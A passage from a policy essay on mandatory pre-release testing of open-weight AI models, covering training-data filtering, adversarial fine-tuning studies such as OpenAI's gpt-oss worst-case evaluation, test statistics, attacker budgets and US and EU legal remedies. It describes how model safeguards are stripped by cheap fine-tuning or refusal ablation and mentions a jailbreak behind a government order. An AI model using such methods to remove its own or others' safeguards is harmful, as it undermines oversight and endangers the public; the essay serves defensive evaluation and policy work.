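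This weakness may matter less than it seems. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model adds less. But a model can read hundreds of papers and connect them for someone who wouldn't understand any of them. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, and models with more knowledge of a subject may too, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

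Filtering also seems to work better for some dangers than for others. It can keep out precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but it has not reliably prevented general behaviour such as toxic language, which requires no special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering for OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and that results have been poor for narrower scientific topics. Larger models might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains. Hacking is particularly difficult because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

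### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried data removal on a leading open-weight model in October 2026. The company announced the restriction when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-weight class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It offered hosted access first and promised to publish the full weights by November 4.

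*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement between models from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. It also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a real sacrifice for a company that sells its models partly on their technical skill.

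So much ability may have remained partly because Moonshot did not start from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added. Unless Moonshot had also filtered K3's original data, leaving cyberattack material out of the later training could not remove what K3 had already learned. The later training also included a great deal of programming and long, multi-step tasks, and a model that gets better at those is likely to get better at hacking.

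It is unclear whether anyone has tested how easily the lost ability returns. Testers could fine-tune the published model on a modest amount of cyberattack material and see how close it gets to the 90.5% score. If a few hundred examples were enough, the removal would have hindered attackers only briefly, but if it took a large, expert-made collection, other developers would have good reason to copy Moonshot.

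The model's size would give some protection in either case. At the 16 bytes per weight used earlier, fine-tuning the whole model would take about 48,000 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of 600 H100 chips. Methods that train only a small set of added weights would need far fewer chips, but still more than most individuals have. However, an attacker may not need to fine-tune the model if the 81% that comes with the download is enough.

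### Hosted models are vulnerable too

MacCarthy was right that people can also strip the safeguards from hosted models by fine-tuning them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own service, with as few as ten examples and for less than $0.20. Gomes concludes that restricting the distribution of weights addresses only part of the problem.

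This is a good reason to test hosted fine-tuning services in the same way, but the two kinds of release are still not equally risky, because a company can monitor its hosted service and shut it down. Monitoring is far from perfect, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful examples as an unsolved problem, but a company can still stop an attack that it missed at first.

Distillation is harder to counter, because withdrawing the original model doesn't affect a copy on someone else's computers. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have had few such answers to copy. In the joint government assessment, K3 did not run code of its own choosing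 on the target in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

If The Decoder is right, monitoring a hosted model can limit what others copy from it as well as what they do with it. But the explanation is speculative, and K3 may have had less training in hacking. K3.1 Pro did far better on a hacking test three months later, so if Anthropic's filters slowed Moonshot, they did not do so for long.

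A distilled copy has its own weights, so a mandate can require its developer to have the copy tested before publishing them, as it would for any other model. The possibility of distillation is therefore a weak argument for exempting open-weight models from testing.

### What a test without tampering can establish

A bad result from an unaltered model is fairly conclusive. If the model can break into a network as released, everyone who downloads it will have that capability. An evaluator could therefore test the unaltered version first and, if it already exceeds the permitted level of risk, issue an adverse finding without altering it. That would save computing power and avoid creating an even more dangerous version.

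A good result is much weaker evidence. The model may have refused, its training may have suppressed the knowledge, or it may never have learned the subject, and an evaluator who can only send prompts often can't tell which. Testing a version without refusals would rule out the first explanation, but Che and colleagues' results show that even a determined search with prompts can miss suppressed knowledge. Testing with prompts also can't show what the model could learn from new data. A good result could therefore support clearing the model for hosted access with the company's safeguards in place, but not for publishing its weights.

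Most developers have nevertheless relied on tests of this kind. When Casper and colleagues published their review in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same for Inkling.

Tampering tests can't prove that a model is safe either. O'Brien and colleagues say that other attacks would probably bring out more harmful capabilities than theirs did. A clearance should therefore state what the evaluators tried, including how much training they did and on what kind of data, so that others can judge how much more effort a real attacker might make.

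## What should a test by adversarial fine-tuning have to include?

A law that requires tampering tests has to specify how hard the evaluator must try. Otherwise a lab could fine-tune a model for an afternoon, find nothing, and truthfully report that it had tested the worst case. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, is a good starting point because the company published much of its method.

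### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible at biology and hacking. They simulated an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

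That assumption doesn't fit the top of the budget range very well. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $6.3 million at $3 an hour. An attacker with $9 million could afford that much computing, but might not be able to afford the staff to use it.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

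For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it a mixture of public and in-house questions. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in published protocols for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. They gave the model a terminal and a browser but blocked websites that gave away the solutions.

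The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On long questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The altered model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It outscored o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its danger threshold, on only one of the company's four main biology tests, by one point.

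The hacking training achieved little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI's ordinary training had already targeted these general weaknesses.

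OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of them came close to gpt-oss. The exception was a new test based on unpublished laboratory protocols, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead before and after the extra training. This result deserves some weight because practical know-how that is not online is probably harder for an attacker to get elsewhere.

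OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, a model at that level can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. It gave them an early draft, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, for example by adding training data on protocol debugging and replacing an outdated virology test. SecureBio also ran its own tests and found the altered gpt-oss generally better than an unaltered DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable than o3.

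The review improved the study, but OpenAI kept its scope narrow. METR (2025) reports that recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days and that nobody asked it to judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and before it published its account, OpenAI had it remove one reference to an earlier draft.

METR also asked what scores would make a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. The choice of threshold can decide the result. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, every model OpenAI compared beat the 63% scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts scored by pooling their answers. Outsiders could assess how hard OpenAI had tried, but not whether the model had passed a standard fixed in advance.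 Under a mandate, the regulator should set the threshold before testing starts.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits in their testing. They did not retrain the model on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered from its original training data, and they did not fine-tune the comparison models. Their hacking data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their agents used fairly simple tools. They also skipped fine-tuning for AI research, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the threshold. METR adds a case outside the study's assumptions, in which a biology start-up with more money retrains the model for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result.

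The hacking results are also outdated. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a whole simulated network attack without fine-tuning by the testers.

### Defining the worst case

A rule could define the quantity to measure like this:

worst-case capability = the highest score that any permitted attack reaches within a stated budget

An evaluator who simulates tampering can only report the best attack it found, so the most that people could get out of a model may be higher than the test result. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as giving a tighter upper bound on that maximum, which is a little generous. The rule therefore has to require a search demanding enough to make the result informative. The table lists the main choices, with one possible requirement for each.

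| Choice | What OpenAI did | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's money | Assumed a seven-figure computing budget | Results at several budgets, such as $1,000, $100,000 and $1 million |
| Attacker's skill | Used its own researchers and training software | The developer hands over its training software and its own most dangerous altered version, which the evaluator must at least match |
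| Attacker's data | Combined public, in-house and machine-written sets | The same, plus specialist data that government experts hold |
| Methods | Mostly reinforcement learning, with brief trials of others | Refusal ablation, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, alone and combined |
| Tools | Browser and terminal | Also relevant documents and the best available agent software |
| Tasks | Kept some sets out of training | Secret tasks that no attack has trained on |
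| Number of runs | 16 per hacking puzzle, 30 per simulated network | Enough to detect a success rate set in advance |
| Stopping rule | Used a separate set of hacking puzzles to decide when to stop training | The evaluator may stop early after a bad result, but not after a good one |

The requirement on skill addresses a weakness of outside testing. OpenAI is among the best in the world at this kind of training, and a private testing lab with the same budget might get much less out of the same model. If the developer has to submit its own best attack, the evaluator can build on that attack. A developer could submit a weak one, but it would look bad if the evaluator easily beat it.

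Documents belong on the list of tools because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with the question.

The highest of several scores tends to overstate how well an attack works. Suppose an evaluator tries ten attacks that each have a true score of 50%, and tests each one on its own 200 tasks. Some will score above 50% by luck and others below, and the best of the ten will come out about 5 points too high on average. Picking the best attack using one set of tasks and then scoring it on a fresh set removes this bias. Wallace and colleagues did something similar for hacking, with one set of puzzles for training, another for deciding when to stop training and a third for the final score.

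The evaluator can stop once fine-tuning has made the model too dangerous and a fresh set of tasks has confirmed the result, just as it need not alter a model that is already too dangerous. If scores stop rising before that point, the evaluator should spend the rest of the budget on another approach, because it may just have chosen poor training data.

Attackers can also try again when they fail. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching public software for flaws on their own computer, but would probably set off an alarm much sooner when attacking a bank's live systems. A rule should therefore state how many attempts count, and allow far more for attacks that a person can rehearse in private.

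### Who sets the budget

The attacker's budget affects how dangerous a model looks more than any other choice in the test's design. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. A test should therefore estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to make the model dangerous. A single pass or fail would hide the difference between a model that becomes dangerous for $500 of computing and one that takes $5 million, so the requirements in the table include results at several budgets.

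Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who change nothing and rely on published tricks
- skilled developers, who have one machine with a few chips and use publicly available fine-tuning tools
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agent software around it
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and expertise match those of a model developer

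The budget should reflect the most capable group that might plausibly publish its work, because most misusers have little money but can download a model that a more skilled group has already altered. Actors in the top group can do more, but many of them could train a dangerous model of their own, so withholding one set of weights would only delay them briefly. The professional team looks like the right standard, and a budget of around $1 million fits it.

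The regulator should set the minimum budget for the test. Developers would prefer a small budget because it would make their models look safer, and an evaluator on a fixed fee would prefer one because the work would cost less. The evaluator should be free to exceed the minimum if it sees a promising attack.

A dollar figure also goes out of date. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years. An attack that costs $1 million when the regulator clears a model would cost $250,000 four years later, and the weights would still be available. Better methods, which nobody can predict, could lower the cost further.

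However, an attacker four years from now would probably start from a newer model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026 the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best proprietary models. At that pace, a test only needs to allow for the prices of the next year or two, which on the same assumption means doubling the budget at most. Falling costs are a bigger problem for the law, because a dollar figure written into a statute could stay there for a decade. The regulator should therefore be able to revise it every year.

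### Measuring what a release adds

A rule could build its measure of marginal risk on the same scores:

marginal risk = worst-case score of the new model − worst-case score of the best open-weight model already available

The evaluator should attack the new model and the older one in the same way, with the same budget and tasks. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible set-up for a system to find out what it can do, but keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to compare two systems. A mandated evaluator would need both kinds of test, because a set-up designed for the new model might not suit the older one.

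OpenAI compared an adversarially fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rivals that it had not fine-tuned, because it lacked the capacity to do the same to all of them. The comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little risk. A government evaluator could adversarially fine-tune the leading open-weight models once, store the altered copies securely and compare every new candidate with them.

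The argument for this baseline is that blocking a model helps only if it keeps something from attackers. If a hundred thousand people have already downloaded a model that gives the same help with a virus, withholding another one deprives hospitals and researchers of its benefits and does little to hinder a terrorist.

The objection to using the best existing open-weight model as the baseline is that the baseline rises whenever a better model is released. Suppose the rule allows an increase of up to 5 points and the best open-weight model scores 40%. If developers then release eight models in two years, each scoring 4 points higher than the last, the best score reaches 72% without any model failing. Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both warn about this build-up. A model released without testing can also raise the baseline, which makes it easier for other developers' models to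 pass.

The baseline can even move during a test. When OpenAI began its comparison, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open-weight rival to gpt-oss. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, which reduced gpt-oss's marginal risk even though gpt-oss had not changed. The baseline can also rise quickly because open models are not far behind closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites UK AISI's July estimate that the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models trail those of the best closed ones by four to seven months.

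To limit the build-up, the regulator could freeze the baseline on January 1 and measure every release that year against it. In the example, the second model of the year would then fail because it would be 8 points above the frozen score. The evaluator should also compare the worst-case score with an absolute ceiling, which does not move when other developers publish. The two comparisons can conflict if a foreign model is already above the ceiling, so the evaluator should report both.

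Scores also miss some of what a release adds. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while GLM-5 needs at least ten such chips. If two such models had equal scores, the formula would give the smaller one a marginal risk of zero, even though many more people could run it and alter it. An evaluator should therefore also compare a model with the best one that runs on similar hardware.

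### How many tasks are enough

Any test uses a limited number of tasks, so part of the difference between two models is luck. If a model's true success rate is about 50% and the evaluator gives it 200 tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

The comparison model's score has the same uncertainty. The errors combine as follows:

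√(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 percentage points

At the usual 95% level, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before we can be confident it is real. With 200 tasks per model, a gap of less than about 10 points could easily be chance.

Many existing tests are smaller than that. OpenAI's protocol-debugging test has 108 questions, so by the same calculation a gap of less than about 13 points would be inconclusive. When Wallace and colleagues describe gpt-oss as "within noise" of its rivals on a test, they mean the test could not detect a difference between the models, which does not show that they are equal. Even if one model really is 10 points better, a comparison that gives each model 200 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting the difference.

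This uncertainty matters a great deal if the law sets a limit. Suppose the limit is an increase of 5 points and the evaluator measures 4. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 14. If the law blocks a model only when the evaluator proves that the increase exceeds the limit, a small and careless test becomes the easiest to pass. If the developer has to prove that the increase is below 5 points, its model would have to score at least 5 points below the best existing model, which would stop nearly every competitive release.

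The best way to reduce the margin of error is to use more tasks. Cutting it from 10 points to 5 takes four times as many, or about 800 per model. Giving both models the same tasks also helps, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error with 200 tasks falls from 5 points to 3.5. Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

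No evaluator is going to build 800 simulated company networks, so for long exercises like these it will have a handful of scenarios and should run each one many times. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the chance that it will fail ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%. After 30 attempts, the chance of no success falls to about 4%. UK AISI and CAISI saw Kimi K3 complete the whole attack once in ten runs, so another ten runs of the same model might well have shown no successes. If an evaluator clears a model because it failed the test, the evaluator should state the highest success rate that the test could have missed.

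### Which models need the full test

Few developers do anything like this voluntarily. Writing for RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed a four-part standard of "proportional evaluation" for the risks specific to open weights in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four parts, and most met none. Some developers may have done more than they disclosed, but an outsider deciding whether to trust a model can't rely on undisclosed work.

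A universal duty would require the full test for every open-weight model above a compute floor. This rule would be simple, and developers could not avoid the full test by doing badly on a screening test. It would also catch unexpectedly dangerous models. But at $1 million of computing per model, attacking one model from each of those 37 families would have cost $37 million, much of it spent on models far behind the frontier.

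Projects such as Apertus 1.5 would bear the burden. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS lead the project, which publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that fully open models like theirs still trail other open-weight models in ability. Their team ran manual tests before release on subjects including weapons, hacking and health advice. The larger version took about 7 × 10^24 operations to train, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token and counting the original Apertus model it builds on. That is well above a floor of 10^24, while the smaller version would be just below it. A seven-figure attack on either would be a heavy demand on a public research project and would probably reveal little.

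Some of the specification would still matter for Apertus. The project publishes weights from several stages of training, including some from before the final stages that align the model's behaviour. Instead of removing the finished model's refusals, someone may be able to start from an earlier version. An evaluator should therefore examine every version the developer plans to publish, or at least the most capable one with the fewest safeguards.

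*The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock et al., 2026) offers a way to decide when a test is worth requiring. It weighs an evaluation against the computing, staff effort and disruption imposed on the developer, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, the testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. An evaluation must also be suitable, meaning it provides meaningful information about the risk. A million-dollar attack on a model far below the danger level would have trouble meeting that standard.

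Tse and colleagues also want the testing effort to match the model. They would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, require standard tests for those that equal them, and allow simplified evaluation for those well below the frontier. But this scale moves with the frontier. If closed models become dangerous enough, an open-weight model could be well below them and still help someone make a pathogen. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this elsewhere in their framework by recommending full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning.

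A duty triggered by screening is better, provided the screening includes some tampering. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long biology questions, so screening that left its refusals in place would have missed the ability. Refusal ablation takes few enough resources that the evaluator could apply it to every model above the compute floor, then give each model a browser and a terminal and run a few hundred tasks.

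The trigger should leave room for error. With 200 tasks, chance could hide a gap of 10 points, and a full attack might add several more. A sensible rule might require the full test for any model that came within 15 points of either the absolute ceiling or the best altered open-weight model. The regulator should also give the full test to a few randomly chosen models that fell short of the trigger. If several turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would know that the screening was too weak.

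## Should an adverse finding advise, delay or forbid release?

Once an evaluator has its scores, the developer will want to know what it may do next. The invented model Larch-2 got an adverse finding because its altered version completed a simulated network attack. Suppose the evaluator issued that finding on a Tuesday. What the developer may do on Wednesday depends on which of three legal effects the finding has:

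- Advisory: the developer may publish the weights but has to answer for the decision, for example by explaining publicly why it went ahead.
- Delay: the developer has to wait for a fixed time, until it has fixed the problem, or until defenders have had time to prepare.
- Prohibition: the developer may not publish until an evaluator has tested the model again and issued a new finding.

### What each kind of mistake costs

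If an evaluator wrongly clears an open-weight model, nobody can take the weights back once they are released. If it wrongly delays one, the developer loses time and some customers but can still publish later. With a hosted model, the company can correct either mistake.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a three-month wait would settle whether a model is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous model does 50 units of harm a month, while holding back a harmless one costs 1 unit a month in lost benefits. (These numbers are invented.) If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, waiting is worthwhile when:

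p × months of harm × 50 > (1 − p) × 3 months × 1

If the company would notice the harm and switch off a hosted model after two months, delaying release is worthwhile when p is above about 3%. For an open-weight model that people would go on misusing for two years, the threshold is about 0.25%, or one chance in 400.

The gap is smaller in some cases. If a hosted model helps someone start an epidemic in its first week, switching it off in the second week does little good. The harm from an open release also counts only until people could have got the same help elsewhere. If another developer is going to publish an equally dangerous model in five months, withholding this one prevents five months of harm, and the threshold rises to about 1.2%. A three-month wait could also use up most of the time in which an open-weight model is competitive, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best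 proprietary models in December.

### Advice after a compulsory test

OpenAI proposed the clearest version of an advisory rule in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the proposal and criticises it provision by provision. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release but could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model but would have to disclose the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

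Khan sees legitimate value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its users, and thinks the arrangement is workable for most risks. The arrangement is weakest for catastrophes, because disclosure does not prevent a release that the evaluator warned against, and a later lawsuit does not undo the damage. Khan also objects that the rule on missed deadlines "binds least when capacity is thinnest", and suggests a time-limited extension instead.

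That objection is stronger for open weights. If CAISI finishes testing a hosted model a month late, after launch, the company can still act on the result. A result that late would not matter much for Larch-2, because the developer would already have published the weights.

An adverse finding would still have some force if it were only advisory. Cloud companies might decline to offer the model, and the developer's board would have to overrule a written warning to release it. Many developers would probably hold the model back, but mostly those that would have been careful anyway.

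The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, looks much stricter. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and forbid anyone to deploy such a system without taking part. Developers would have to hand over their weights, code and training data on request. The penalty for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day.

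The bill covers open releases. It defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system". It does not define "open-source", so a developer might argue that a model with a restrictive licence is not open-source. But publishing the weights would still count as deployment, because it provides access outside the developer's custody.

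Under the bill, an adverse finding is only advisory. The developer gets a formal report on the risks, but there is no pass mark, so Larch-2's developer can publish on Wednesday if it has cooperated fully. However, the bill sets no deadline for the department to finish and provides no appeal. A developer that has not supplied requested documents is not in compliance, so the department could delay a release for months by repeatedly asking for more.

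### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the government real power to stop a release. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model above the bill's compute threshold if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This includes open-weight models, because the bill's definition of "deploy" covers making a model available to others for copying and modification. The procedure has five steps:

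1. The Secretary serves a provisional order on the developer, and it takes effect at once. A preliminary judgement is enough. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides that the risk is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. The Secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
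3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the ruling if that comes sooner.
4. Before it lapses, the Secretary can replace it with a final order. This requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly but must make a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

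The timetable is demanding for both sides. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10, the Secretary may rule as late as day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order. The developer may have to wait 45 days before a court will hear any challenge except a constitutional one. The Secretary can also choose the officer who conducts the hearing.

Anyone who breaks an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison. An order would also cover versions of the model that someone had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. This would prevent a developer from making a trivial change and publishing the result under a new name.

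But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using and sharing them. The procedure therefore works for open weights only if the Secretary acts before release. The Secretary is not required to do so, and without an order the developer may publish. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

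The imminence requirement also fits poorly, because Larch-2 may become dangerous only when someone fine-tunes it, perhaps months after release. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which gives the Secretary some discretion, but a developer could plausibly argue that a model nobody has yet misused presents no imminent risk.

The expiry dates protect developers from an official who imposes an order and forgets about it. If the Secretary forgets to renew an order on a hosted model, a new order easily corrects the mistake. But if the Secretary forgets to renew an order on Larch-2, the developer can publish the weights on day 91, and a new order can't recall them.

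Neither bill is close to passing. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four other sponsors introduced theirs on July 23, and it went to committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, though the White House might still not welcome a new law.

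### What "recall" means for copied weights

Under article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first open a structured dialogue, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

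These remedies come from product law. The Act defines a withdrawal as a measure to stop a system already in the supply chain from reaching the market, and a recall as a measure to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions refer to AI systems, meaning finished products, but article 93 applies the terms to models.

An open-weight model is harder to recall than a car. A car maker knows roughly who bought its cars, and each owner has only one to return. A model developer can delete its own upload, ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove theirs, and tell known business customers to stop using the model. Most European companies might comply to avoid legal and reputational risk, but these steps would not affect copies held by people the developer cannot identify. Common open licences such as Apache 2.0 also give users an irrevocable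 right to keep using what they downloaded, so the developer may have no legal claim against them.

Of the three remedies, only restriction before release can keep open weights from the people most likely to misuse them. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before publishing a model, so in practice the Commission would need early warning of the danger.

### The Fable 5 order as a prohibition without a procedure

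The US government has already prohibited access to leading models once, without any of these procedures, though those models were hosted rather than open-weight. It did so in a letter that Anthropic received on June 12, 2026, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

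A reported jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, prompted the order. Sexton writes that another company found it and told administration officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the order to conversations between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed used the technique to find a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but outsiders could not compare its account with the government's because the letter did not set out the government's concern in detail.

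The government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to some users on June 27, and on June 30 the Commerce Department told the company that it had lifted the controls, according to MeriTalk. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported. Sexton complains that the administration never explained what had changed to make the model safe, or why OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has similar abilities, had faced no such order.

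The episode took less than three weeks, and the FRONTIER Act's procedure might have taken longer. But Anthropic had no published standard to meet, no deadline for a decision and no stated conditions for getting its models back. It had to negotiate, and a company on worse terms with the government might have waited longer. Anthropic still said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

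If this order had applied to an open-weight model, barring foreigners would have meant barring publication, because nobody can check the nationality of everyone who downloads a file. A jailbreak would also be a strange reason to block an open-weight model, because an evaluator should assume that users will remove its refusals anyway. An order issued after release, as this one was, would have achieved almost nothing.

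The FRONTIER Act is partly a response to such improvisation. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still use its export-control powers by citing another reason, such as keeping advanced technology from a rival country.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

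Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to have statutory power over releases. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that officials need to be able to stop or discourage releases that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. Khan compares this framework, which the company published in June, to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, with officials able to stop or reverse a deployment that fails. Quartz (2026) reports that civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

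In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. Under these principles, the government could block risky training, and a company with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of that limit to itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

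The waiting period applies to a model's use inside the company, so it would not determine when anyone could publish weights. But it shows that a leading developer considers a fixed wait of two or three months tolerable, at least for companies with other products to sell in the meantime.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". The term means an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, usually to keep out competitors.

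This worry is especially strong for open weights. Anthropic sells hosted access and competes with companies that give away models nearly as good, so it would gain from any rule that held those models back. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's proposal. Whether a testing rule protects start-ups or entrenches the leaders depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and OpenAI specified neither.

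Amodei had already answered part of the charge in July, in a statement of Anthropic's position on open-weight models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning them and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. Amodei wanted the same mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and a complete exemption for less capable ones from start-ups and universities.

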